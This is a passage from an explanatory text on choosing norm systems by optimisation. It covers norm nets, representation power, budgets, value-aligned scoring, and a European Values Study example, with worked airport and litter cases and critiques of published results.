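| n₃ | Obligation(all_passengers, fulfil_form) | n₁ | n₂ | n₄, n₅ |
| n₄ | Obligation(locals, fulfil_form) | none | none | none |
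| n₅ | Obligation(visitors, fulfil_form) | none | none | none |

The permission n₁ lets passengers cross without doing anything else, so it excludes both registration and a form for all passengers. Registration and this form can replace each other because the authority can learn who is crossing from either one. The form for all passengers generalises the forms for locals and for visitors.

Of the 32 possible norm systems, 13 are sound by this definition, counting the empty one. Some contain both n₄ and n₅, which together oblige everyone to fill in a form, just as n₃ does. The definition allows this because neither norm generalises or replaces the other. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues therefore add a rule to their calculations that forbids choosing the full set of norms that a more general norm directly covers, which leaves ten norm systems.

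### How a missing relation misleads

Free crossing is mutually exclusive with requiring everyone to fill in a form, but the norm net records no relation between free crossing and requiring locals to do so. The pair {n₁, n₄} therefore counts as sound, even though it allows locals to cross without stopping and also obliges them to stop and fill in a form. The pair {n₁, n₅} has the same conflict for visitors.

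The omission affects the results. When Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues search for the sound norm systems with the most norms, they get {n₁, n₄}, {n₁, n₅}, {n₂, n₄} and {n₂, n₅}. The first two are contradictory. The other two are doubtful, because if registering passports can replace a form for everybody, it can presumably replace a form for locals or for visitors. An authority might want to check visitors twice, but it should choose that deliberately.

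A program could fix this for free crossing at the airport by copying each norm's relations to the more specific norms it covers, but that would not work everywhere. For example, a ban on all vehicles in a park excludes a permission for ambulances to drive in. The vehicle ban also covers a ban on bicycles, which is compatible with the ambulance permission. Somebody therefore has to check whether the more specific norm still overlaps with the norm that the general one excludes.

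A program that only compares formulas would not find the clash either, because n₁ permits one action and n₄ requires a different one. The conflict comes from the explanation that passengers may cross with no further action. If the authority meant only that nobody will be turned away at the border, free crossing would be compatible with requiring a form, and treating n₁ and n₃ as mutually exclusive would be the mistake. The policymaker should therefore write down what each norm means as well as its formula.

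Checking every pair by hand soon becomes impractical, because the number of pairs rises from ten for five norms to almost two million for two thousand proposals, as in Madrid. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of relations to future work. They took generalisation and substitutability from earlier research by Morales and others, who identified these relations empirically while agents were using the norms. That evidence is not available for a proposal that no society has tried.

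Reviewing the solver's answer takes less work than reviewing the whole norm net. If the solver returns ten norms, a person can check their 45 pairs, record any missing relations, and run the selection again. This will catch contradictory pairs like {n₁, n₄}, but not an exclusivity that someone recorded by mistake, because the solver never returns a norm system that contains the pair. The policymaker should therefore ask for a reason for each exclusivity before entering it.

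### Norms already in force

Most societies start with some norms. The airport in the example may already forbid passengers to leave luggage unattended (n₆) and oblige them to go through passport control (n₇). Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues add such norms to the norm net, along with their relations to the candidates, such as the exclusivity between passport control and free crossing.

The policymaker can then treat the existing norms as fixed. Every norm system considered must contain n₆ and n₇, which rules out free crossing and leaves the other four candidates. This option fails if two norms already in force exclude each other, because no sound norm system can contain both. The policymaker must first repeal one of them.

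Alternatively, the policymaker can evaluate existing norms alongside the candidates, without favouring either. In one example, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assume that free crossing costs nothing and that each existing norm costs a little to maintain. The best norm system then keeps the luggage rule but replaces passport control with free crossing. If free crossing instead has a high political cost, because neighbouring countries may object, the best system keeps both existing norms.

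This flexibility can bring in better norms, but the calculation may also remove passport control when the policymaker only intended to consider some new rules. The policymaker can combine the two options, since the mathematics allows each norm to be fixed separately. An airport could fix the norms imposed by a treaty or a higher authority and leave the rest open to selection.

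## Select a set of norms within a budget

A norm net records which candidate norms can go together, but the policymaker still has to choose among them. At the airport, a person could list the ten permissible norm systems and compare them. With 500 candidates there are 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, so Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues turn the choice into an optimisation problem for a computer. In their maximum norm system problem, each norm n has a numerical representation power r(n), and the task is to find the sound norm system with the largest total.

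### One variable per norm

Each norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the policymaker enacts the norm and 0 otherwise. For k candidates, the program maximises

r(n₁)·x₁ + r(n₂)·x₂ + … + r(nₖ)·xₖ

subject to inequalities that encode the relations in the norm net:

| Relation | Constraint | At the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Two norms exclude each other | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 |
| Two norms can replace each other, directly or through a chain | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 | x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 |
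| One norm is an ancestor of the other | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 | x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1, x₃ + x₅ ≤ 1 |
| A general norm directly covers m specific norms | the m variables add up to at most m − 1 | x₄ + x₅ ≤ 1 |

Enacting both free crossing (n₁) and passport registration (n₂) would make x₁ + x₂ equal to 2, so the first inequality rules it out.

The last row is the extra rule, which is not part of soundness. It forbids enacting all the specific norms under a general one. For example, the policymaker cannot enact both the form for locals (n₄) and the form for visitors (n₅), which fall under the form for everybody (n₃). As written, the rule fails when a general norm covers only one specific norm, because m − 1 is then zero and the policymaker can never enact the specific norm, even by itself. *Optimising participatory budget allocation* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by applying the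 rule only where there are at least two specific norms. *Encoding Ethics* (Serramia and colleagues) omits the rule and keeps only constraints on pairs.

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues call this problem a linear program because the objective and the constraints are weighted sums. Strictly, it is an integer program, since the variables must be whole numbers. Computers solve ordinary linear programs quickly, but the answers may be fractions. Suppose three norms all exclude one another and each has a power of 1. Setting every variable to ½ satisfies the inequalities and gives a total of 1.5, but a norm cannot be half enacted, so the true maximum is 1. Solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi use the fractional answer as an upper limit. They fix one variable at 0 and then at 1, solve the two smaller problems, and discard any branch whose limit is no better than the best whole-number answer so far.

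### Hard in theory, manageable in tests

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove this from the maximum independent set problem, which is already known to be NP-hard. That problem is to find the largest set of points in a network such that no line joins any two of them. They treat each point as a norm with a power of 1 and each line as an exclusivity. The largest sound norm system is then the largest independent set, so a fast method for selecting norms would also find maximum independent sets quickly.

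The solver can handle thousands of norms on an ordinary desktop computer. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) tested it on 27,000 artificial problems. The hardest settings took about 1.6 seconds with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Exclusivities made the problems harder, while generalisations made them easier, because choosing a general norm removes every norm beneath it. The size of the budget made little difference. However, the norm nets were random and only their most general norms could exclude one another, so a real list of proposals might take more or less time.

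### Two measures of representation power

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues want to include as many of the proposed norms as possible. Counting the enacted norms would undervalue a general norm, which stands in for all the norms it covers. They offer two measures that account for this and let the policymaker choose between them.

A norm's inclusion power is a count of the norm itself and the norms it covers, directly or indirectly. It equals 1 plus the inclusion powers of the norms it directly covers, so a norm that covers no others has a power of 1. In the airport example, the norm requiring the form for all passengers has a power of 3, and the other four norms have 1 each.

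Generalisation power is instead calculated from the most general norms down. A norm that no other norm covers has a power of 1, and each norm divides its power equally among the norms directly beneath it. Free crossing, registration and the form for all passengers each have a power of 1, and the forms for locals and for visitors each have ½.

The two measures favour different norms. Under inclusion power, the form for all passengers scores highest, with 3 against 2 for any permissible pair. Under generalisation power, it scores only 1, and four pairs tie for the highest score at 1.5: {n₁, n₄}, {n₁, n₅}, {n₂, n₄} and {n₂, n₅}. Serramia (2018), in *Ethics in norm decision making*, says that the process should aim for the most general norms, and in the airport example only inclusion power achieves this. The form for all passengers scores lower under generalisation power because it excludes free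 crossing and can replace registration, so enacting it means giving up a whole point from other norms.

The rule against choosing all the specific norms also affects these results. Without it, {n₁, n₄, n₅} and {n₂, n₄, n₅} would each score 3 under inclusion power, tying with the general form, and 2 under generalisation power, the highest score.

Neither measure reflects whether a society needs the norms. This omission is reasonable if residents proposed the norms and the policymaker finds them all acceptable, but less so if an algorithm produced them. For social laws, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest the opposite criterion of minimality, where a designer restricts agents only as much as necessary.

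### Add costs and a budget

Norms cost something to introduce and enforce. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also allow for costs that are not financial, such as political trouble, if the policymaker can put a number on them. The cost of a norm system is the sum of its norms' costs, and it may not exceed a budget b. Subject to that limit, the program maximises

w_r · (total representation power ÷ R) + w_c · (y − total cost ÷ b).

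The weights w_r and w_c add up to 1 and set the relative importance of representing many norms and saving money. R is the combined power of all the norms that no other norm covers. In the airport example, R is 5 under inclusion power and 3 under generalisation power. The variable y is 1 if the policymaker enacts any norm and 0 otherwise. It prevents the policymaker from getting the maximum score for saving money by enacting nothing. The empty norm system instead scores zero, so any affordable norm with positive power scores higher as long as w_r is positive. The program therefore recommends at least one norm whenever it can, so a policymaker who suspects that no new norm is needed must settle that question before using the program.

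In the example, registration costs 2 because it needs machines and a few staff. The form for everybody costs 5 because someone must collect and process the forms. Each of the two specific forms costs 2. Free crossing initially costs 0, but it costs 6 once Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues add its political cost. Both weights are 0.5.

For example, with free crossing at no cost and a budget of 10, the pair {n₁, n₄} has an inclusion power of 2 and a cost of 2. Its score is 0.5 × 2/5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2/10), or 0.6. Working through every permissible norm system in this way gives the following winners:

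| Cost of free crossing | Budget | Best under inclusion power | Score | Best under generalisation power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | {n₁} | 0.60 | {n₁} | 0.67 |
| 0 | 5 | {n₁} | 0.60 | {n₁} | 0.67 |
| 0 | 10 | {n₁}, {n₁, n₄}, {n₁, n₅} | 0.60 | {n₁} | 0.67 |
| 6 | 4 | {n₂}, {n₄}, {n₅} | 0.35 | {n₂} | 0.42 |
| 6 | 5 | {n₂}, {n₄}, {n₅} | 0.40 | {n₂} | 0.47 |
| 6 | 10 | {n₃} | 0.55 | {n₂} | 0.57 |

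Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues publish all six results for inclusion power and the two results with a budget of 5 for generalisation power. Their results match the table except that they miss two ties. When free crossing costs 6 and the budget is 5, they list the two specific forms but not registration, which scores the same. When free crossing costs nothing and the budget is 10, they list {n₁, n₄} and {n₁, n₅} but not free crossing alone.

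The second omission matters more. Both published pairs are contradictory because exclusivities are missing from the norm net, and free crossing alone is the only one of the three answers without a contradiction. A policymaker can find ties by adding a constraint that forbids exactly the norm system just found and running the solver again. If the new answer has the same score, the two are tied, and people can choose between them on other grounds.

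The rule against choosing all the specific norms has a drawback when the general norm costs more than the specific ones combined. Separate forms for locals and visitors cost 4 together, while the single form for everybody costs 5. An authority with a budget of 4 could afford to collect a form from every passenger, but the program does not allow it.

### A larger budget changes more than what is affordable

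This formula measures cost as a fraction of the budget, so doubling the budget halves the penalty for each unit of money spent, even if the old budget already covered everything the policymaker wanted.

Dividing costs by the budget can change which norms are selected. If free crossing costs nothing and inclusion power is the measure, free crossing alone is the best choice for any budget below 10. Between 10 and 15, the best choices are free crossing plus one of the specific forms, and above 15 the best choice is the form for everybody. An authority with more money would thus replace free crossing with a form for everybody, even though that form always costs 5 and the authority could already afford it with a budget of 5. To avoid this, the policymaker can divide costs by a fixed amount, such as the total cost of all the candidates, and use the budget only as a limit.

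Weights can also rule out a set of norms that no permissible alternative improves on. Suppose free crossing costs 6 and the budget is at least 5. Registration plus a form for locals has an inclusion power of 2 and costs 4. No permissible alternative has more inclusion power for the same cost, or at least as much for a lower cost. Yet this combination does not win under any choice of weights. Any weights that rank it above registration alone rank the form for everybody, which has an inclusion power of 3 and costs 5, above both.

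In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) reject weighted sums for this reason. They instead compute the whole Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. They do this for projects in Barcelona and Warsaw, using residents' votes and the government's values as the two criteria. The policymaker then sees every reasonable compromise, including those a weighted sum would miss.

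### Is it better than going down a list?

A city could instead rank proposals by votes and accept them in order until the money runs out. In the 2019 paper, Serramia and colleagues compare this method with optimisation in two Barcelona neighbourhoods. The optimisation uses the same kind of program, but with votes in place of representation power. The proposals are projects, such as benches for elderly people, rather than norms.

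The Eixample neighbourhood had €500,000 to divide among 22 proposals. Funding them in list order covered the top 17, which had 3,000 votes in total. The optimiser replaced one expensive cultural project with three cheaper ones, raising the total to 3,199 votes.

At other budgets the gap is much wider. With €300,000, ranking stops after eight proposals and 1,531 votes, because the ninth costs slightly more than the money left. The optimiser's selection has 2,629 votes. The city could get most of that gain without optimisation by skipping the ninth proposal and continuing down the same list, which would bring the total to 2,529 votes.

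Skipping proposals that the city can no longer afford does not always work so well. Barcelona did this in its 2020–2023 round, but in the Sants district the first four proposals used up most of the money. The five proposals that the city eventually approved had about 60% of the votes that another selection could have received within the same budget. Optimisation helps most when a few expensive proposals are only slightly more popular than many cheap ones. It also handles exclusivities and substitutes, which Serramia and colleagues say participatory budgets do not usually account for.

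### Optimal social laws

Adding up the norms' individual scores assumes that each norm contributes the same amount whichever others are in force, but norms often depend on each other. For example, a duty to fill in a form and an officer's duty to read it achieve little without each other. Earlier work by Morales and others included complementarity as a relation between norms, but Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues did not adopt it.

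In *Optimal Social Laws* (2010), Thomas Ågotnes and Michael Wooldridge instead judge a whole law by its effect on the system. As in Shoham and Tennenholtz's work, the designer needs a full model of the system, and a law deletes some of the agents' actions. The designer then checks which objectives hold in the restricted system. The best law is the one whose benefit most exceeds the cost of implementing it.

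Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, give a version in which each objective is a logical formula with a value attached. The score of a law η is

g(η) = (sum of the values of the objectives that hold under η) − (sum over agents of cost per deleted action × number of that agent's actions deleted).

Suppose a law's score rises by 10 if two robots never collide and by 4 if each can always reach a charging point, and every deleted action subtracts 2. With no law, the robots can reach the charger but may collide, so the score is 4. A law that deletes three actions prevents collisions but cuts one robot off from the charger, so the score is 10 − 6 = 4. If deleting a fourth action makes the robots take turns in the corridor, both objectives hold and the score is 14 − 8 = 6. The fourth deletion raises the score only in combination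 with the other three, which a sum of separate values for each norm could not represent. In some cases, the best option can be to impose no law.

This approach requires a model of every state of the system, which an engineer can write for two robots in a corridor but nobody can write for an airport full of passengers. Wu and colleagues convert their version into an integer program as well, and extend it to agents who may lie about their costs. For a city with two thousand proposals, the norm net is more realistic. Policymakers could save the detailed model for a few proposals whose effects they expect to interact.

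### What the policymaker settles before the solver runs

People make most of the decisions before the solver starts. They choose the candidate norms, record how the norms relate to each other, assign each one a cost, fix the budget, pick a measure of representation and set the weights.

The choice of candidates alone can decide most of the outcome. According to Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026), residents of Barcelona submitted 1,982 proposals for a budget of €30 million. Technical checks reduced these to 823, and a round of prioritising reduced them to 204, of which 76 went ahead. About nine in ten proposals had dropped out before the final selection, which is the step a solver would perform.

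The simplest way to test an answer is to change one number at a time. Serramia and colleagues did this for Eixample by raising the budget from zero in steps of €10,000. At the airport, the most doubtful number is the political cost of free crossing. With a budget of 5 and equal weights, free crossing wins if its cost is below 2 and loses if it is above 2, under either measure, so the authority doesn't need to settle whether the cost is 4 or 6. The authority should also vary the weights. When free crossing costs 6 and the budget is 5, raising the weight on representation from 0.5 to just over 0.6 makes the form for everybody win under inclusion power.

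*Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2007) presents a method for choosing projects when weights and scores are both known only roughly. The method computes every combination of projects that no other combination beats across the whole range of possible values. An index then shows which projects would remain good choices whatever further information came in. *Robust portfolio modeling with incomplete cost information and project interdependencies* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2008) extends the method to uncertain costs, varying budgets and projects that affect one another.

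The same reasoning works for norms. If free crossing costs nothing, no undominated norm system under inclusion power includes registration, so the authority can drop it without agreeing on weights. *PROBE* describes software that applies a stricter test to a whole portfolio. A portfolio passes only if, for all the costs and benefits considered possible, no alternative could deliver more benefit without costing more.

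These numerical tests all keep the relations fixed, so they will not reveal a mistake in the norm net. The policymaker should also rerun the program with each doubtful relation added or removed. If the airport authority records that free crossing excludes the forms for locals and for visitors, the three-way tie at a budget of 10 disappears and free crossing is the only best choice.

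## Score norms by the values they promote

In the airport authority's calculations so far, a norm system scores higher for representing more proposals and for costing less. The calculations don't account for whether the norms serve anything people in the society care about, such as safety or free movement. To take values into account, the policymaker needs to know how far each norm promotes or demotes each value, and how much each value matters.

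### Values attached to norms by hand

In the 2017 method of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, the policymaker lists the values that each norm supports and ranks the values without ties. The lowest-ranked value gets a utility of 1. Every other value gets 1 plus the utilities of all the values below it, so the utilities are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's score is the sum of the utilities of the values it supports, so a norm that supports only the top value scores one point more than a norm that supports all the others. A norm system's score is the sum of its norms' scores. The objective includes this total as a third term, with its own weight, alongside representation and cost.

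At the airport, free crossing supports free movement and the other four norms support safety. If the society prefers free movement, that value has a utility of 2 and safety has 1. If only values count, the highest-scoring sets combine free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors, at 3 points each. These pairs are contradictory, and adding the missing exclusivities rules them out. Free crossing alone then scores 2 and only ties with registration plus one of the specific forms, since those two norms score 1 each for safety.

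A year later, Serramia and colleagues replaced the list with a rate between −1 and 1 for each norm and value, so that a norm can also demote a value. Free crossing has a rate of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the other norms have the opposite rates. They again report the two contradictory pairs as winners, but their formula does not give this result. If free movement is worth 2 and safety 1, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and every other norm scores 1 − 2 = −1. Free crossing should therefore win alone, because adding a form to it lowers the total to 0.

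Their program also divides the total by the sum of all the candidates' scores, which is −3 in this case. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order, so a policymaker should divide by the sum of the absolute values of the scores instead.

The 2018 method lets the policymaker leave some values unranked against each other, but then uses random numbers to decide which counts for more. Two runs on the same data can therefore favour different values.

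Another weakness of hand-set rates is that nothing keeps the rates of different norms consistent. A policymaker could rate both a duty to clean up litter and a ban on cleaning it up as good for civility, and the program would accept both.

### Judge the action, then score the norm

In *Encoding Ethics*, Serramia and colleagues remove this inconsistency by rating actions instead of norms. Each value v has two judgement functions. By the standard of v, α⁺(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to do action a, and α⁻(a) measures how praiseworthy it is not to do it. Both range from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy). They must satisfy α⁺(a) · α⁻(a) ≤ 0, so doing an action and not doing it cannot both be praiseworthy, or both be blameworthy, for the same value.

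An action includes its circumstances, so cleaning up litter in one's way is a different action from cleaning up all the litter one can see. In the litter example, the judgements are:

| Action | Civility: doing it | Civility: skipping it | Timeliness: doing it | Timeliness: skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean litter in one's way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean all litter in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
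| Kick litter out of one's way | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Not cleaning up the litter is neutral for civility because the litter does not belong to the agent. Kicking it aside saves time but may spread rubbish, block another person's path or hurt someone.

A promotion function π(v, n) then turns these judgements into a number between −1 and 1 for how much norm n promotes value v. Serramia and colleagues require every such function to have the following properties:

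- **Dependency:** the result depends only on the norm's operator and the two judgements of the action.
- **Coherence between operators:** if permitting an action promotes a value, obliging it cannot demote that value, and prohibiting it cannot promote it. The same holds with promotion and demotion swapped.
- **Neutrality:** if doing and skipping the action are both neutral, so is every norm about it.
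- **Pursuit of the praiseworthy:** if the action is good to do, permitting or obliging it cannot demote the value, and prohibiting it cannot promote the value.
- **Avoidance of the blameworthy:** if the action is bad to do, permitting or obliging it cannot promote the value, and prohibiting it cannot demote the value. Obliging it must also be at least as bad as permitting it.

Many functions meet these conditions. Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

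- π(v, obligation of a) = (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2
- π(v, permission of a) = ε · (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2
- π(v, prohibition of a) = −(α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2

The policymaker chooses ε between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions count for nothing, and at 1 they count as much as obligations.

The last input to the score is the relevance r(v) of each value, which converts the ranking into numbers. Serramia and colleagues say that no universal formula exists and give one example. Values in the lowest rank have a relevance of 1, and values in any other rank have 1 plus the relevance of each lower rank, counted once however many values share that rank. This matches the 2017 series except that values can now tie. If three values tie at the bottom, each has a relevance of 1 and the value above them has only 2. A norm that fully promotes the three lower values therefore scores higher than one that fully promotes only the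 higher value.

The value alignment score of a norm system Ω adds everything up:

va(Ω) = sum over norms n in Ω, and over values v, of π(v, n) · r(v).

The value-aligned norm selection problem is to find the sound norm system with the highest score. It can be solved with the same kind of integer program as before, using alignment scores instead of representation power and no budget.

A norm's score does not depend on whether anyone obeys it, so a duty to clean has the same score in a tidy society as in one where people ignore the duty. Some researchers instead attach values to states of the society, which lets them score a norm by its effects.

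### The litter example worked through

The candidates are a duty to clean up litter in one's way, a duty to clean up all litter in sight, and a permission to kick litter aside. Any two are either incompatible or redundant, so the policymaker can enact at most one. Serramia and colleagues set ε to 1 and rank civility above timeliness, which gives civility a relevance of 2 and timeliness a relevance of 1. The duty to clean up litter in one's way promotes civility by (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 and timeliness by (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5, so its score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

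| Norm | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Score with civility first | Score with timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to clean litter in one's way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Duty to clean all litter in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Permission to kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The duty to clean up litter in one's way scores highest when the society ranks civility first. If the society cares more about timeliness, both duties have negative scores and the permission to kick litter aside has the highest score, 1.

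These results depend on how much more civility matters than timeliness, which the ranking does not specify. If timeliness keeps a relevance of 1 and civility has a relevance r above 1, the narrower duty scores 0.4r − 0.5 and the wider one 0.5r − 1. When r is below 1.25, every candidate has a negative score and the best choice is to enact nothing. The narrower duty scores highest when r is between 1.25 and 5, and the wider duty scores highest when r is above 5. The example selects the narrower duty because its formula sets r at 2.

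Values that have no bearing on litter can therefore change the outcome. If the society adds privacy and equality to its ranking, between civility and timeliness, the relevance of civility rises from 2 to 8. The wider duty then scores 3 and the narrower one 2.7, so agents must clean up everything they see. A policymaker can prevent this by removing values that are neutral towards all the candidate norms before calculating relevances.

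The result also depends on which norms are candidates. If a prohibition on kicking litter aside were added, it would score 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 when civility is ranked first, more than any of the three current candidates. It is compatible with the duty to clean up litter in one's way, and the two together would score 1.3.

### Why permissions never beat obligations

These formulas imply that an obligation to do something judged good overall never scores lower than a permission to do it. Serramia and colleagues point this out for a single value when the action is wholly praiseworthy, but it also holds for the full score. Let J be the sum over all values of r(v) · (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a))/2. An obligation to do a scores J, a permission scores εJ and a prohibition scores −J. If J is positive, the obligation scores at least as much as the permission, and they tie only when ε is 1. If J is negative, the prohibition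 scores higher than both. A policymaker who considers all three norms for every action will therefore select obligations and prohibitions, and will select a permission only when a tie is broken in its favour.

This conflicts with the common moral view that some actions are good to do but not wrong to skip. Donating a kidney to a stranger, for example, might be rated 1 to do and 0 to skip. The linear function gives a duty to donate a promotion score of 0.5, and a permission to donate can never score higher. But in the ethics literature that Serramia and colleagues summarise, an obligation promotes a value only if the action is both good to do and bad to skip, while a permission requires only that the action be good to do.

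This result does not follow from the required properties, because they compare obligations with permissions only for blameworthy actions. For praiseworthy actions, a policymaker could score a permission by how good the action is to do, and an obligation by the smaller of that number and how bad the action is to skip. If the linear formula is kept for everything else, this function still meets all the conditions. In the litter example with civility first, the score for the duty to clean up litter in one's way would then fall from 0.3 to −0.5, because skipping it is neutral for civility. A permission to clean would score 1.1.

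The other consequence is that the score doesn't separately count the freedom people lose when a norm obliges them, because it depends only on the operator and on how people judge the action. Adding freedom to the list of values does not help. Freedom means having a choice, so cleaning and not cleaning are both neutral towards it, and a duty to clean scores zero on freedom. If the policymaker instead marks cleaning as bad for freedom, the duty loses points, but a permission to clean can't gain any, and under the linear function a ban on cleaning gains points for promoting freedom.

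A policymaker could express the difference by setting rates by hand, marking a duty as bad for freedom and a permission as good for it. A policymaker who prefers to judge actions can subtract a penalty from the score for the freedom lost through each obligation and prohibition. Optimal social laws do something similar by applying a penalty for every action they delete.

### The European Values Study

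Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with the European Values Study, a survey held every nine years since 1981 in up to 47 countries and regions. They use the 2017 answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The imagined policymaker considers four norms, which permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. The policymaker cannot both permit and prohibit the same action.

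The two values are religion and permissiveness. In one survey question, respondents rate how important religion is in their lives. Serramia and colleagues count those who answer "very important" or "important" as religious, and assume that they rank religion above permissiveness and that everyone else does the reverse. They give the country the larger group's ranking. They use each group's share of the respondents as the relevance of its preferred value, instead of applying the formula, so in Sweden religion has a relevance of 0.31 and permissiveness 0.69.

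The judgements come from two other questions. Respondents rated their agreement that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement), and the formula −(x − 3)/2 converts an answer x to a number between −1 and 1. They also rated whether divorce can be justified from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and (x − 5.5)/4.5 converts those answers to the same range. Religious people's answers are used as the judgements for the value of religion, and everyone else's as the judgements for permissiveness.

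| Country | Religious respondents | Non-religious respondents | Adoption: religion | Adoption: permissiveness | Divorce: religion | Divorce: permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 371 (31%) | 818 (69%) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Albania | 1,029 (72%) | 400 (28%) | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Czech Republic | 374 (22%) | 1,361 (78%) | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The survey has no questions about refraining from adoption or divorce, so Serramia and colleagues assume that refraining from an action has the opposite effect of performing it, and to the same degree. With ε at 1, a permission then promotes a value by the number in the table. Permitting adoption in Sweden scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56.

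| Country | Permit adoption | Prohibit adoption | Permit divorce | Prohibit divorce | Norms selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.70 | −0.70 | Permit both |
| Albania | −0.62 | 0.62 | −0.29 | 0.29 | Prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Permit both |

Serramia and colleagues conclude that the policymaker needs to know how people interpret each value as well as how the values are ranked. Sweden and the Czech Republic rank the values the same way, but religious Swedes approve of adoption by same-sex couples and religious Czechs are slightly against it. Religious Swedes are also more favourable to both actions than non-religious Albanians. The Czech result on adoption is the closest, and with the same judgements, the method would prohibit adoption if more than about 57% of Czech respondents were religious.

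The case shows that the method can run on real data and give different results for different societies, but it uses little of the method. Each score is the average of the groups' average answers, weighted by each group's share of respondents. Apart from rounding and missing answers, this equals the average answer of all respondents, so the values and their ranking have no effect on the result. A policymaker would get the same norms by ignoring religion and permitting whatever scores above the midpoint of the scale. Dividing people by any other trait, such as age, would leave the scores unchanged.

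The survey questions are also imperfect substitutes for the judgements. Someone may think that same-sex couples make slightly worse parents on average and still want the law to let them adopt. A religious person may accept divorce for reasons unrelated to religion. Serramia and colleagues call the case a proof of concept and say the method would still apply if some of its assumptions needed changing. They do not ask whether citizens would endorse the selected norms. It is a separate question whether the majority's ranking should decide such matters at all.

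The candidates include no obligations, which hides the problem with permissions. A duty to divorce whenever divorce is justified would score 0.70 in Sweden, the same as the permission. If ε were even slightly below 1, the method would choose the duty.

### Ranking norm systems without weights

Serramia and colleagues acknowledge in *Encoding Ethics* that their approach is "inherently utilitarian" and that it may be impossible to put a number on how good a norm is for a value. Some of them (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) had already proposed an alternative in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, in which the policymaker gives no weights or degrees. They start from the problem that, when scores are added up, many norms serving a minor value can outweigh one norm serving a major value.

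The paper's example is a larger version of the airport. Free crossing supports free movement, and six obligations support safety: showing an identity card, showing a passport, passing a security check, and filling in a customs form, which has three versions (for everyone, for foreigners or for locals). This time, free crossing excludes all six in the norm net. If free movement ranks above safety, free crossing scores 2. The passport, the security check and the customs form for everyone score 1 each, so together they win with 3, even though the society ranks free movement higher.

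In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call these "mediocre norms" and argue that adding utilities causes the problem, whatever the norms and values are. The problem therefore also affects the 2023 score, which adds up the contributions of individual norms.

The qualitative method uses only the ranking of the values and information about which norms promote which values. It first ranks the individual norms using lex-cel, a method from social choice theory, which studies how to combine preferences. A norm ranks higher if it promotes more of the top-ranked values, with ties broken by the next rank of values, and so on. The method then compares norm systems in the same way, counting how many of the top-ranked norms each contains, then how many from the next rank, until the counts differ.

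Serramia and colleagues base this comparison on two axioms. A single norm is preferable to any set of only lower-ranked norms, and adding a norm never makes a norm system worse.

When free movement ranks first, free crossing is the only norm in the top class, and the six obligations share the lower one. Free crossing has the counts (1, 0), and the passport, security check and customs form together have (0, 3). Free crossing wins because its first number is higher. If safety ranks first, or the values tie, the best choice is to require the security check and the customs form for everyone, with either the passport or the identity card.

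A policymaker can find the best norm system with an integer program instead of listing every system. Serramia and colleagues prove that the program gives the same answer if each norm has a weight of 1 plus the total weight of all the norms in lower classes. Free crossing gets a weight of 7 and each of the six obligations gets 1, so free crossing outweighs all six together. These weights express only the order of the norms, and they grow quickly. With ten classes of ten norms, each norm in the top class would need a weight of more than two billion, which can cause rounding errors in a solver. The policymaker can avoid this by maximising the number of norms chosen from the top class, fixing that number, and then doing the same for each lower class in turn.

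The drawback of this method is that it allows no compromise. Free crossing would beat a thousand safety norms as easily as three, even if it did very little for free movement and the safety norms prevented many deaths. The method also counts norms, so splitting the security check into a bag check and a body scan improves a norm system's count without making anyone safer. And because the method considers only whether norms promote values, a norm that badly harms the most important value can still count in a norm system's favour.

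### Grades of promotion and demotion

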